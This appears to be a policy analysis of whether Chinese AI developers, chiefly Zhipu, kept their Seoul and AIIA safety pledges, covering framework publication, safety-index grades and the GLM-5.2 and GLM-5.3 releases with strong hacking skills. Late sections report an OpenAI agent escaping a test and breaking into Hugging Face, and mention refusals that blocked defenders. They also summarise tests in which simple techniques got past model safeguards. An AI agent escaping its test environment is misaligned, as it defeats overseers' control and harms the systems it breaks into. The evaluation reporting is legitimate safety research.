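Before either pledge, Concordia was already arguing that China was concerned about AI safety, and the pledges later added to its evidence. Its spring report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), came out on 14 May 2024, a week before Zhipu signed in Seoul. The report relied on research and diplomacy, including nearly fifteen Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety and China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with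 Concordia's Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, came out five days before the report. Its summary said that safety work in China was "much more advanced" than people generally appreciated.

In the *Time* article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Concordia founder Tse (2025) attacked the competition argument's reasoning: "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" He began with evidence about the state. Xi Jinping had warned the Politburo of "unprecedented" risks, the national emergency plan now listed AI safety alongside pandemics, and regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. China had also issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years. This evidence concerns government actions rather than company promises. It supports the view that the government cares about some kind of safety,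 but is little evidence of whether Zhipu would delay a model.

In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Matt Sheehan (2024) also gives the promises a minor place. He found "mounting evidence" that China shared Western concerns about extreme risks and traced those concerns from elite scientists to Party documents, but he gave Zhipu's signature only one sentence. He also noted that Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, had signed a joint statement by Chinese and Western experts in Beijing two months before Seoul. According to Concordia's review, that statement set five red lines for AI: copying itself without human approval, seeking power, assisting weapons development, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people. Zhang's signature on these specific limits is better evidence of his views than his bland remarks at Seoul, although the statement did not commit his company to a test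 or a release rule.

Summaries of Sheehan's work can easily omit his caveats. He wrote that leading Chinese companies had published relatively little safety research, unlike American ones, and that China had many other reasons to sign the Bletchley Declaration, chiefly a fear of being shut out of international rule-making. China Media Project cites him while criticising a belief among Western researchers that "we are all in this together", but his 2024 article does not go that far. In it, he warns that *anquan* is ambiguous and ends by calling binding agreements between the two countries a long shot.

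Sheehan (2026) has since proposed "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, an approach that he writes does not require belief in "good faith pledges". Each country would reduce the risks of its own systems for its own security, whatever the other did, while the two exchanged some methods of testing for dangerous abilities. On this view, an American company has reason to test its models even if Zhipu does not. If Chinese officials said they took a risk very seriously, Americans could not just take their word for it, but detailed conversation would often reveal whether the officials had thought hard about the problem.

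Others who want an agreement with China leave the companies out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, published the memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* in 2026. It quotes Xi, other senior officials and several scientists over three pages, but mentions neither pledge. The promises matter little to MIRI's case because the memo is about China's willingness to coordinate with other governments.

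### Four ways to claim too much

None of the Carnegie or Concordia authors treats a signature as adoption, as if a company that promised to set thresholds had thereby set them. Singer comes nearest with his "consensus", but he claimed agreement that safeguards were needed, not that they existed. People who want Chinese developers to adopt safety frameworks, which they usually call Frontier Safety Policies, have been blunt about the gap between promising and adopting. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a forum post proposing that China require such policies, complained that no leading Chinese company had published one. It added that DeepSeek had documented no safety testing before it released the weights of its V3.2 model, although DeepSeek had promised in the AIIA commitments to red-team every model before release. DeepSeek may have done so without publishing anything,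 but its signature alone does not show whether it did.

A more common error is to read promises about content and data as promises about catastrophic risk. Singer made this error when he took the AIIA promise of red-teaming to include a search for severe threats. Concordia's review came close to it when it said that the domestic pledge's section on "frontier" research aligned with international priorities. That section is about newer uses such as agents and robots, whereas "frontier" in Seoul meant highly capable general-purpose models.

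The alliance's own tests suggest that it had mainly ordinary content security in mind, since that was the subject of most of its benchmarking. Concordia reports that the safety benchmark the alliance launched with CAICT in April 2024 covered ethics, data security and content security. A few questions dealt with hazardous chemicals or a model's possible hostility to humanity.

Tse's article raises a similar problem with regulation. He offers mandatory safety assessments before release as evidence that China takes AI safety seriously, but Concordia's review describes those assessments as tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. His colleague Ng was more precise in a talk, *AI Policy in China*. He said that the rules had so far focused on social stability and data security, but that regulators could add tests of whether AI systems help with biological weapons if they became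 worried about that risk.

*Anquan* does not always mean censorship, either. Sheehan examined a Party decision from July 2024 that called for oversight of AI safety. The decision grouped AI safety with disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. The undefined "high-risk scenarios" in the revised pledge of July 2025 are harder to classify. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the promise about them a "possible nod" to catastrophic misuse, and the pledge's wording does not support a more confident reading.

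Companies can also get credit for the work of state laboratories. The most detailed Chinese counterpart to a Western safety framework in 2025 came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that signed neither pledge. It published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia that July, as a model for developers to adopt. The framework has two kinds of limit:

- A yellow line is an early warning. A developer whose model approaches one should strengthen its protections and oversight before going on.
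- A red line marks an unacceptable risk. Crossing one can lead to restrictions on further development or public release.

One red line for biology, for instance, is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework names question sets for measuring how near a model is to it. Such red lines and measures are much closer to the thresholds the Seoul signers promised than anything in the AIIA text.

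The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models against its limits. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven areas of risk and found that no model had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most had crossed the one for persuading and manipulating people. AI Frontiers considered the work a significant step for China and noted that the laboratory had used evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute. But in August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that risk scores on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

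No one in this debate explicitly credits the signers with the Shanghai framework, and AI Frontiers correctly attributes it to a state-backed laboratory. But writers implicitly conflate the signers with other Chinese groups when they add up evidence for "China". Tse notes that Chinese papers on frontier safety more than doubled in a year. Concordia's review found 24 key research groups in this field at the end of 2024, only five of which were private company laboratories. The number of papers could therefore rise without any change at the companies that signed.

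Zhipu now has a better claim to some of this work than the other signers. Three of its staff are among the eight contributors to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion framework for open models published in November. It adopts the Shanghai red and yellow lines, and recommends that developers of open models act at an earlier point than developers of closed ones, because they cannot take back a release. Zhipu's part in writing the framework shows that people at the company understand the problem. But the framework is guidance for developers in general, and helping to write it does not bind Zhipu to follow it.

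The overstatement with the clearest examples is counting the companies that signed instead of what they did. Singer counted companies to show how widely the promises reached. A year later China Daily, a state-run newspaper, wrote that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had highlighted voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. In that line, the newspaper named the alliance but nothing that any signer had done, and by then 22 companies had signed. The international report adds little independent support for the claim because Singer and Ng contributed to it.

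Concordia's review said it would look at Chinese companies' commitments, the alliance's activity and the views of company leaders because the companies revealed so little about their internal safety practices. That was sensible in early 2025, but such evidence can mislead when it substitutes for information about the practices themselves, as the refusal rates of MiniMax and Moonshot in Remler's report show.

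Some Chinese institutions now ask for better evidence too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends coordinated verification, so that outsiders can check, compare and track safety commitments and their implementation. Its contributors include staff of CAICT and of five signers: Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent. The report does not represent their employers' positions, so it does not commit those companies to outside inspection.

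### Promises as a first step

The advocates can fairly reply that they never offered the promises as proof. Singer described voluntary commitments as a floor to build on, Concordia stressed that nobody could yet see how companies were carrying them out, and Sheehan now argues for cooperation that doesn't require trust. Showing that the promises are weak isn't enough to refute the advocates, because they said so themselves.

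They can also point out that Western companies set a poor standard. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reports on the Future of Life Institute's latest grading of AI developers. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds, and accused them of "moving the goalposts". They gave failing grades to DeepSeek, but also to the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. These findings help the advocates against anyone who holds only Chinese companies to their word, but they count against Singer's hope of convergence. If Chinese developers copy Western practice as it gets weaker, the two sides could fully agree on commitments that restrain them very little.

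The reply also weakens the case of those who use it. If the promises are only a first step, they refute the claim that Chinese developers will not even discuss restraint, but they do not yet contradict the prediction that those developers would fail to match others' restraint. A first step also has to be followed by others within a reasonable time. In January 2025, Singer said the next step should be for more Chinese companies to join the Seoul list and for those already on it to publish safety frameworks.

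## Have the Chinese signers published what they promised?

The three Chinese companies on the Seoul list promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and there is no good evidence that any of them has. The AIIA signers promised much less. Most have published short, general descriptions of how they keep their promises.

### Which signers have a safety framework?

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a public list of the frameworks. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed full frameworks from 12 of the 20 Seoul signers. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other six had published nothing.

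| Seoul signers | Full framework | Partial document | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 American | 9 | IBM | Inflection AI |
| 6 from other countries | Cohere, G42, Naver | Samsung | Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute |
| 3 Chinese | 0 | 0 | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

Newer evidence does not change Zhipu's entry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, records that Zhipu and Mistral signed in Seoul but have not published a framework. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses such frameworks, found none for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in August 2026, eighteen months after the deadline. Zhipu employees helped write a framework for open models, but it does not fulfil the company's commitment because it does not bind the company.

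One record, a Future of Life Institute data sheet from November 2025, contradicts this by marking Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. METR listed no such framework a month later, and the institute reversed the entry in its 2026 edition. The November entry was probably a mistake or a generous reading of some internal policy. An internal policy would not have fulfilled the promise, because the Seoul signers agreed to publish their frameworks.

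The evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI is older, from December 2025. They joined the Seoul list three days before the Paris summit, so they could hardly have written a document from scratch by the deadline. But Nvidia and Magic joined on the same day, and both were on METR's list of publishers by the end of the year.

### How much can three companies show?

None of the three Chinese signers had a full framework, compared with 12 of the 17 others (71 percent). If nationality made no difference and the eight signers without a full framework were a random draw from the 20, all three Chinese signers would be among those eight about 5 percent of the time. This is because there are 1,140 ways to choose three companies from 20, and 56 ways to choose three from the eight. If IBM and Samsung count as having published, only six companies are left without a framework, and the figure falls to just under 2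 percent (20/1,140).

This result deserves much less weight as evidence against chance than researchers often give to results below 5 percent, because it depends so heavily on single companies. If Zhipu published a framework tomorrow, seven signers would still lack one, two of them Chinese. A random draw would put at least two of the three Chinese signers among those seven about 27 percent of the time (308/1,140), so the pattern would no longer be unusual.

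The comparison group also matters, because American companies make up most of the list and publish far more often than the rest. Three of the nine signers from outside the United States have a full framework. If those three were drawn at random from the nine, none would be Chinese about 24 percent of the time (20/84). The figures are consistent with Chinese companies being unusually reluctant to publish, but they are almost as consistent with American companies being unusually willing.

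The calculation also treats each company as independent evidence. But the three Chinese signers work in the same market, under the same government, and each can see that the others have published nothing. If they share one reason for not publishing, such as a lack of interest from Chinese customers, they are closer to one observation than to three.

Looking at each company's promise separately is more useful. Zhipu had almost nine months between the Seoul and Paris summits to write a framework, and it could choose its own risks and thresholds. It missed a clear deadline and still had not published a framework well over a year later. Zhipu broke its promise, whatever the other 19 companies did, but one company's failure can't support a general claim about how Chinese developers behave.

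### Do the American signers pass the same test?

A published document may still leave out most of what the signer promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 frameworks. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight did so for halting development. Only six contained all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

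G42, for example, watches for the point at which a model could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. Meta says it will halt development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Cohere's framework counts as published, although it has none of the three elements.

Judged by content, none of the three Chinese signers meets the standard, compared with six of the 17 others. If the six fuller frameworks were distributed at random among the 20 signers, there would be about a 32 percent chance (364/1,140) that none belonged to a Chinese company. The Chinese record looks less unusual as the test gets stricter, because so many Western signers fail it too.

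Some of the companies that passed have since weakened their commitments. METR's *Published company policies* dates the third version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had earlier committed to pause on its own if necessary, but now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The institute also found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier versions and that Meta had backslid on its own pause commitments.

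The Seoul commitments let a company revise its framework if it announces and explains the changes. But the promise to stop in clause IV has no exception for what competitors do, so a company that carried on because a rival had done so would break it. The American companies have therefore weakened the part of the promise that matters most to the competition argument.

Others did badly from the start. In December 2025 Inflection AI, like Zhipu, was ten months late with its framework, and IBM had still not written one for severe risks. xAI did publish a framework, but the institute's reviewers found that it did not link crossing a threshold to any decision about release, and they considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

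A developer that publishes a framework and then weakens it has still done more than one that never publishes. Anyone can compare Anthropic's current policy with its earlier versions, which go back to September 2023, as the reviewers did when they criticised the company. Zhipu has never said what its thresholds are, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has lowered one.

The weaker American frameworks also make the missing Chinese ones matter in practice. One reviewer complained that none of the developers has to apply its framework strictly when competitors do not follow similar practices. An American signer could therefore treat a Chinese signer's lack of a framework as a reason to relax its own.

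### What have the AIIA signers disclosed?

The AIIA signers promised to disclose their safety measures, but they did not promise a safety framework. CAICT began collecting examples of these measures in March 2025. In July, according to CAICT, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices on a public website. The topics include the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, safety risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

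The website shows that 18 of the 22 signers, or 82 percent, answered CAICT's request. That task was hardly comparable to producing a full framework, as 60 percent of Seoul signers had done. Concordia AI, which had welcomed the original pledge, called the entries brief and "relatively generic" and found that they gave no detailed insight into individual companies' practices. They offer little help to someone who wants to know how MiniMax, for example, red-teamed a particular model before release. If each practice came from a single company, the average was about 2.4 per company, although each company had made six commitments.

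CAICT's January 2026 report is more specific about some of the signers:

- Tencent has built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for vulnerabilities.
- iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and model interfaces and runs penetration tests on them.
- China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risks in its infrastructure and services.
- Alibaba has set requirements for personal data, content, model security and intellectual property that apply throughout a product's life.

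These measures are useful and match what the companies promised about infrastructure, data and risk management, but none of them deals with the danger that a model might help someone make a weapon. On frontier risks, the report says that developers should decide how much risk they will accept. Its example is OpenAI, presumably because CAICT had no good Chinese one. It describes OpenAI's framework as allowing the release only of models that pose a medium risk or less.

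CAICT doesn't claim to have verified the disclosures. It suggests that the industry could use controlled test environments and outside partners to check that the disclosures are true and the practices work. Until someone does this, the 43 practices are self-reported. Most American frameworks are largely self-reported too, though they at least contain specific statements that an outsider could test.

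### Did DeepSeek refuse to sign again?

AI Frontiers interpreted the revised pledge of July 2025 as a second round of commitments, and DeepSeek's reported absence from it could suggest that the company had refused to renew its promise. That would be significant evidence, because DeepSeek is the Chinese developer Americans worry about most often. The opposing view is that the July document was only a plan for follow-up work, that nobody asked companies to sign it, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge.

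The text that CAICT published mostly supports the opposing view. It was written on behalf of the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association and names no company as a signer, so it has no list from which DeepSeek could be missing. DeepSeek was still on the alliance's own list of signers.

The document sets out seven commitments in full, including the new ones on misuse and international cooperation, and calls them a code of conduct, so "work plan" is not quite the right description. The plans for further disclosure and testing appear in CAICT's announcement, not in the commitments. It is unclear whether the companies that signed in December 2024 have accepted the additions. DeepSeek may regard itself as bound by the promise to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios, or it may never have considered the question.

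CAICT's report also does not name the 18 companies that disclosed their practices. Only five companies signed later, so at least 13 of the 18 must be among the original 17 signers. Those numbers alone make it likely that DeepSeek took part. Its participation would show that it had not abandoned the pledge, but readers would learn little about how DeepSeek tests its models from an entry as general as the others.

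### How do outside reviewers grade the Chinese companies?

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades leading developers about twice a year. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies, three of them Chinese: Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards rather than ranking them against each other. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

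| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D- |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

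The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78, a gap of about one letter grade. The gap is widest in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and checks by outsiders. All three Chinese companies failed that category. They did better on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and recent incidents, and Zhipu and Alibaba both scored higher there than Meta and xAI.

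All three companies' scores have also fallen. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Zhipu scored 1.12, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba 0.98. Alibaba's small fall may mean nothing, because the panel gained a member and the institute added two indicators between the editions. DeepSeek's score more than halved, which is harder to attribute to those changes. Zhipu's grade for risk assessment dropped from D+ to F, although the institute's earlier *AI Safety Index* (2025) had noted that the company was sharing more about its risk assessment.

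Zhipu and Alibaba each received a D- for safety frameworks even though neither has one. According to the institute, the reviewers gave them some credit for signing safety commitments and for having dedicated safety teams, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Because the grades partly reflect the promises themselves, they are limited evidence that the companies keep them.

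xAI's position is a warning against relying too much on published frameworks. It has one, and it still scored below Zhipu and Alibaba overall. A framework tells outsiders what a company says it will do, and xAI lost marks largely because of what its products had done, including reports that its chatbot Grok had mass-produced sexual images of children.

The index has another weakness that affects the Chinese companies in particular. The institute acknowledges that reviewers who depend on public information find it hard to tell whether a company does little or only discloses little. Zhipu answered the survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. The index also leaves out MiniMax and 01.AI, so it covers only one of the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul.

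### How do the Chinese companies defend themselves?

In February 2026 The Star carried a *South China Morning Post* story, *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. In it, industry insiders said that Chinese companies were reducing the risks of AI in their own way and that critics should not judge them from a Western perspective.

The reply is partly valid as a criticism of the index. Two of the indicators are whether a company reports to a transparency scheme run by the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China, and whether it has signed a European code of practice. A Chinese company could be very careful and still do badly on both. The institute tries to correct for this by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. In the winter edition, reviewers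 commended several Chinese practices that domestic rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. By the summer they were less impressed. The institute wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected their regulatory environment, and it called leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

Chinese evaluations are not especially favourable either. In July 2025 CAICT released safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. The other two presumably did worse. ChinAI also found that most of the results CAICT reports from its safety tests are anonymised, so a customer would often be unable to tell which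 company a result belonged to.

China Media Project disagrees with the industry insiders and argues that outsiders should measure China's regulations and promises against what they can observe. That is a fair standard for any country, but it favours companies that publish a lot. Zhipu, for example, has no framework, but the institute credits it with some proactive safety research and with measures against the risks of using its models internally.

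However, the reply fails as an answer about the Seoul commitments. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI chose to sign them, and the text lets each company define its own risks and thresholds. A company that wanted to manage risk in a distinctively Chinese way could have described that way in its framework, so cultural differences don't explain the lack of one.

A shortage of computing power may explain more. Tu Jinhao, a former DeepSeek researcher, said in a podcast that the drive to catch up with the United States had overshadowed work on safety, and that most computing resources went into training models. His comments were reported in *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism* on tech360.tv, a Singapore site that uses AI to help present its news, so his exact words may have been different. If he is right about other Chinese developers too, they have a practical reason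 to avoid detailed promises, because running the tests described in a safety framework on every new model can take a lot of computing power.

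## How did Zhipu act when its models gained strong hacking skills?

In the summer of 2026 Zhipu released two models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, each better at attacking computer systems than any earlier open-weight model. It published GLM-5.2 without reporting any test of that ability. Two months later it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, citing safety. Zhipu had promised in the Seoul commitments to set a risk threshold in advance and withhold any model that crossed it until the safeguards were adequate. The two releases are therefore a good test of whether that promise affected its behavior.

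### GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the software. The timing helped it find users. A day earlier, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the US government had restricted Anthropic's two strongest models to US citizens. The following week, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were worried because GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as American models of similar ability.

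The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July. In a summary published on 17 July, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model at its release. The full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), put its hacking skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. In one test, ExploitBench, a model is given a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders, scored 57 percent.

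Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. Leading open models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025.

CAISI's findings on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. It resisted every publicly known method CAISI tried for hijacking an AI agent. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so Zhipu's hosted service may have blocked more than these results suggest.

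SaferAI's results, published in August, were worse for Zhipu. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The two evaluations can be reconciled because CAISI's 30 requests stated a criminal purpose, which GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to recognise. It usually carried out dangerous tasks that came without such a statement.

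CAISI also noted that Zhipu had reported no results of its own on hacking skills, hijacking or safeguards. The company may have tested for these privately, but the Seoul signers promised to be open about how they assess severe risks. Outsiders could learn how dangerous GLM-5.2 was only from foreign testers, a month after its weights became public.

### Tang Jie's case for openness

In July, between the two releases, Zhipu's founder Tang Jie defended open models in an internal memo that Bloomberg obtained. Popa reported that Tang wanted the most advanced AI to stay broadly accessible, not controlled by a select few. Tang thought security came from wide participation, sharing and oversight. Reuters had just reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's best open models, so Tang may have been responding to the Chinese government as much as to the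 US government.

Tang's argument, when applied to hacking, is mainly about defenders. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to the people who have to fix them, and most of those people do not work for the large companies that American developers choose as partners. The best example for his side also dates from July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the American company whose site hosts most open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on leading American models stopped them from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

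Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated. He told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can, and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

Papadatos has the stronger argument about hospitals. Hugging Face employs some of the best AI engineers in the world, so its success with GLM-5.2 is weak evidence about organisations that could not run such a model at all. But the case does show that refusals can hurt defenders, a harm that closed developers rarely mention.

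Tang's argument also supports wide access more than it supports publishing weights. A company can give thousands of defenders access to a model on its own servers and still cut off anyone who abuses it. Tang could reply that someone then has to decide who counts as a defender, and that a small software project or a company outside America's alliances may be turned away. This is a fair objection to how Anthropic and OpenAI distribute their strongest hacking models. But if openness always made people safer, no level of hacking skill could justify withholding the weights. Zhipu had promised in Seoul to name such a level, and it withheld some weights five weeks after the memo became public.

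### The announcement of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu wrote that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training.

However, the ability was only partly a surprise. Axios reported that Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, explains that the company wanted the model to get better at finding flaws, but that its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company had intended. A developer that trains a model to find flaws should probably expect it to get somewhat better at exploiting them too.

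Zhipu published these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: building attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Mythos 5 is a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without the safeguards against hacking, and only vetted organisations can use it. The model card lists Mythos 5's scores under Fable 5. GLM-5.3 was slightly better than its American rivals at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into attacks.

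Zhipu reported these scores itself, but CAISI's results on ExploitBench give some reason to trust them. CAISI measured 21 percent for GLM-5.2, close to Zhipu's 24 percent, and 32 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3, the same as Zhipu's figure. The ExploitGym row is harder to interpret because Zhipu ran that test only on Chinese models and took the American figures from elsewhere. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, also points out that Zhipu adjusted the time limit for each model's speed, so "six hours" does not mean six hours of clock time.

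### Why did Zhipu hold back the weights?

Zhipu said in its launch post that GLM-5.3's new abilities created "clear dual-use risks" and that it was therefore releasing the model in stages, according to a news report reposted by traeai. Selected security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Zhipu planned to publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing its security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions, through what the company called a trusted access programme.

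Zhipu said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It wanted these safeguards to block attacks without blocking people who were fixing bugs, teaching security or testing systems with permission.

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) lists the outside partners as researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six Chinese security teams, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The parent companies of those two teams have signed the AIIA commitments. The partners' tests found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. This work was useful, but it mostly measured how well GLM-5.3 could find flaws in other people's software, rather than how easily a criminal could get the model to help with an attack, which is what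 a safeguard has to prevent.

Zhipu presented the launch as a service to defenders. It offered to audit open-source projects. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes OpenVuln, a tool released the same day that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. Tang called the model "ready for cyber defense" in a post quoted by KrASIA. According to Axios, Zhipu also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were out.

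Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, this was "the first time a Chinese lab is publicly justifying a delayed open release" with safety considerations. Wagner saw it as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. Wagner's opinion is well informed but not fully detached, since Zhipu employees later helped write Concordia's framework for open models.

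Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more critical. On 17 August he warned that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and he linked to Zhipu's launch page. Brockman has a commercial interest in discouraging free rivals, and his company's agent had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before, but neither fact makes him wrong. He objected to the release of the weights, and a two-week delay does not address that objection.

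### The release

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026). noze gives 25 August, which would make the delay eleven days.

GLM-5.3's licence adds one clause to the MIT licence. A company that sells access to AI models and has revenue above $10 billion a year, counting its affiliates, must pass a security review by Zhipu before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Zhipu decides what the review covers. The clause could make a few giant cloud companies more careful, and it could also give Zhipu some leverage over its largest competitors. It would not stop criminals, who would fall below the revenue threshold and would not ask for permission. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model that Zhipu released a day earlier, has a plain MIT licence.

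Hardware limits who can run the full model. It has 753 billion parameters, and even the most heavily compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes. Cornelißen calculates that a computer costing about 10,000 euros can barely run a moderately compressed version, and argues that an attacker with that much money could already have paid for access to a commercial model. But Cornelißen also notes that no provider can block someone who runs the model at home. By 2 September people had downloaded the full model 94,403 times, according to noze. Hugging Face later showed 410,074 downloads in a month.

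### What did outside testers find?

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. According to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, CAISI estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems. GLM-5.2 had been about as far behind in June, so Zhipu's models had improved about as fast as the American ones over the summer.

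Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks without human help and that Zhipu had released it "without meaningful safeguards". Simple techniques got past its protections in most tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers also accepted that GLM-5.3 could help defenders.

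Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the numbers behind Anthropic's comparison of hacking skill. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent). The two models were about equally good on this test, since the difference between them is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2.3 percentage points if the attempts were independent. Zhipu's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3, 54 percent, is also close to the 57 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.

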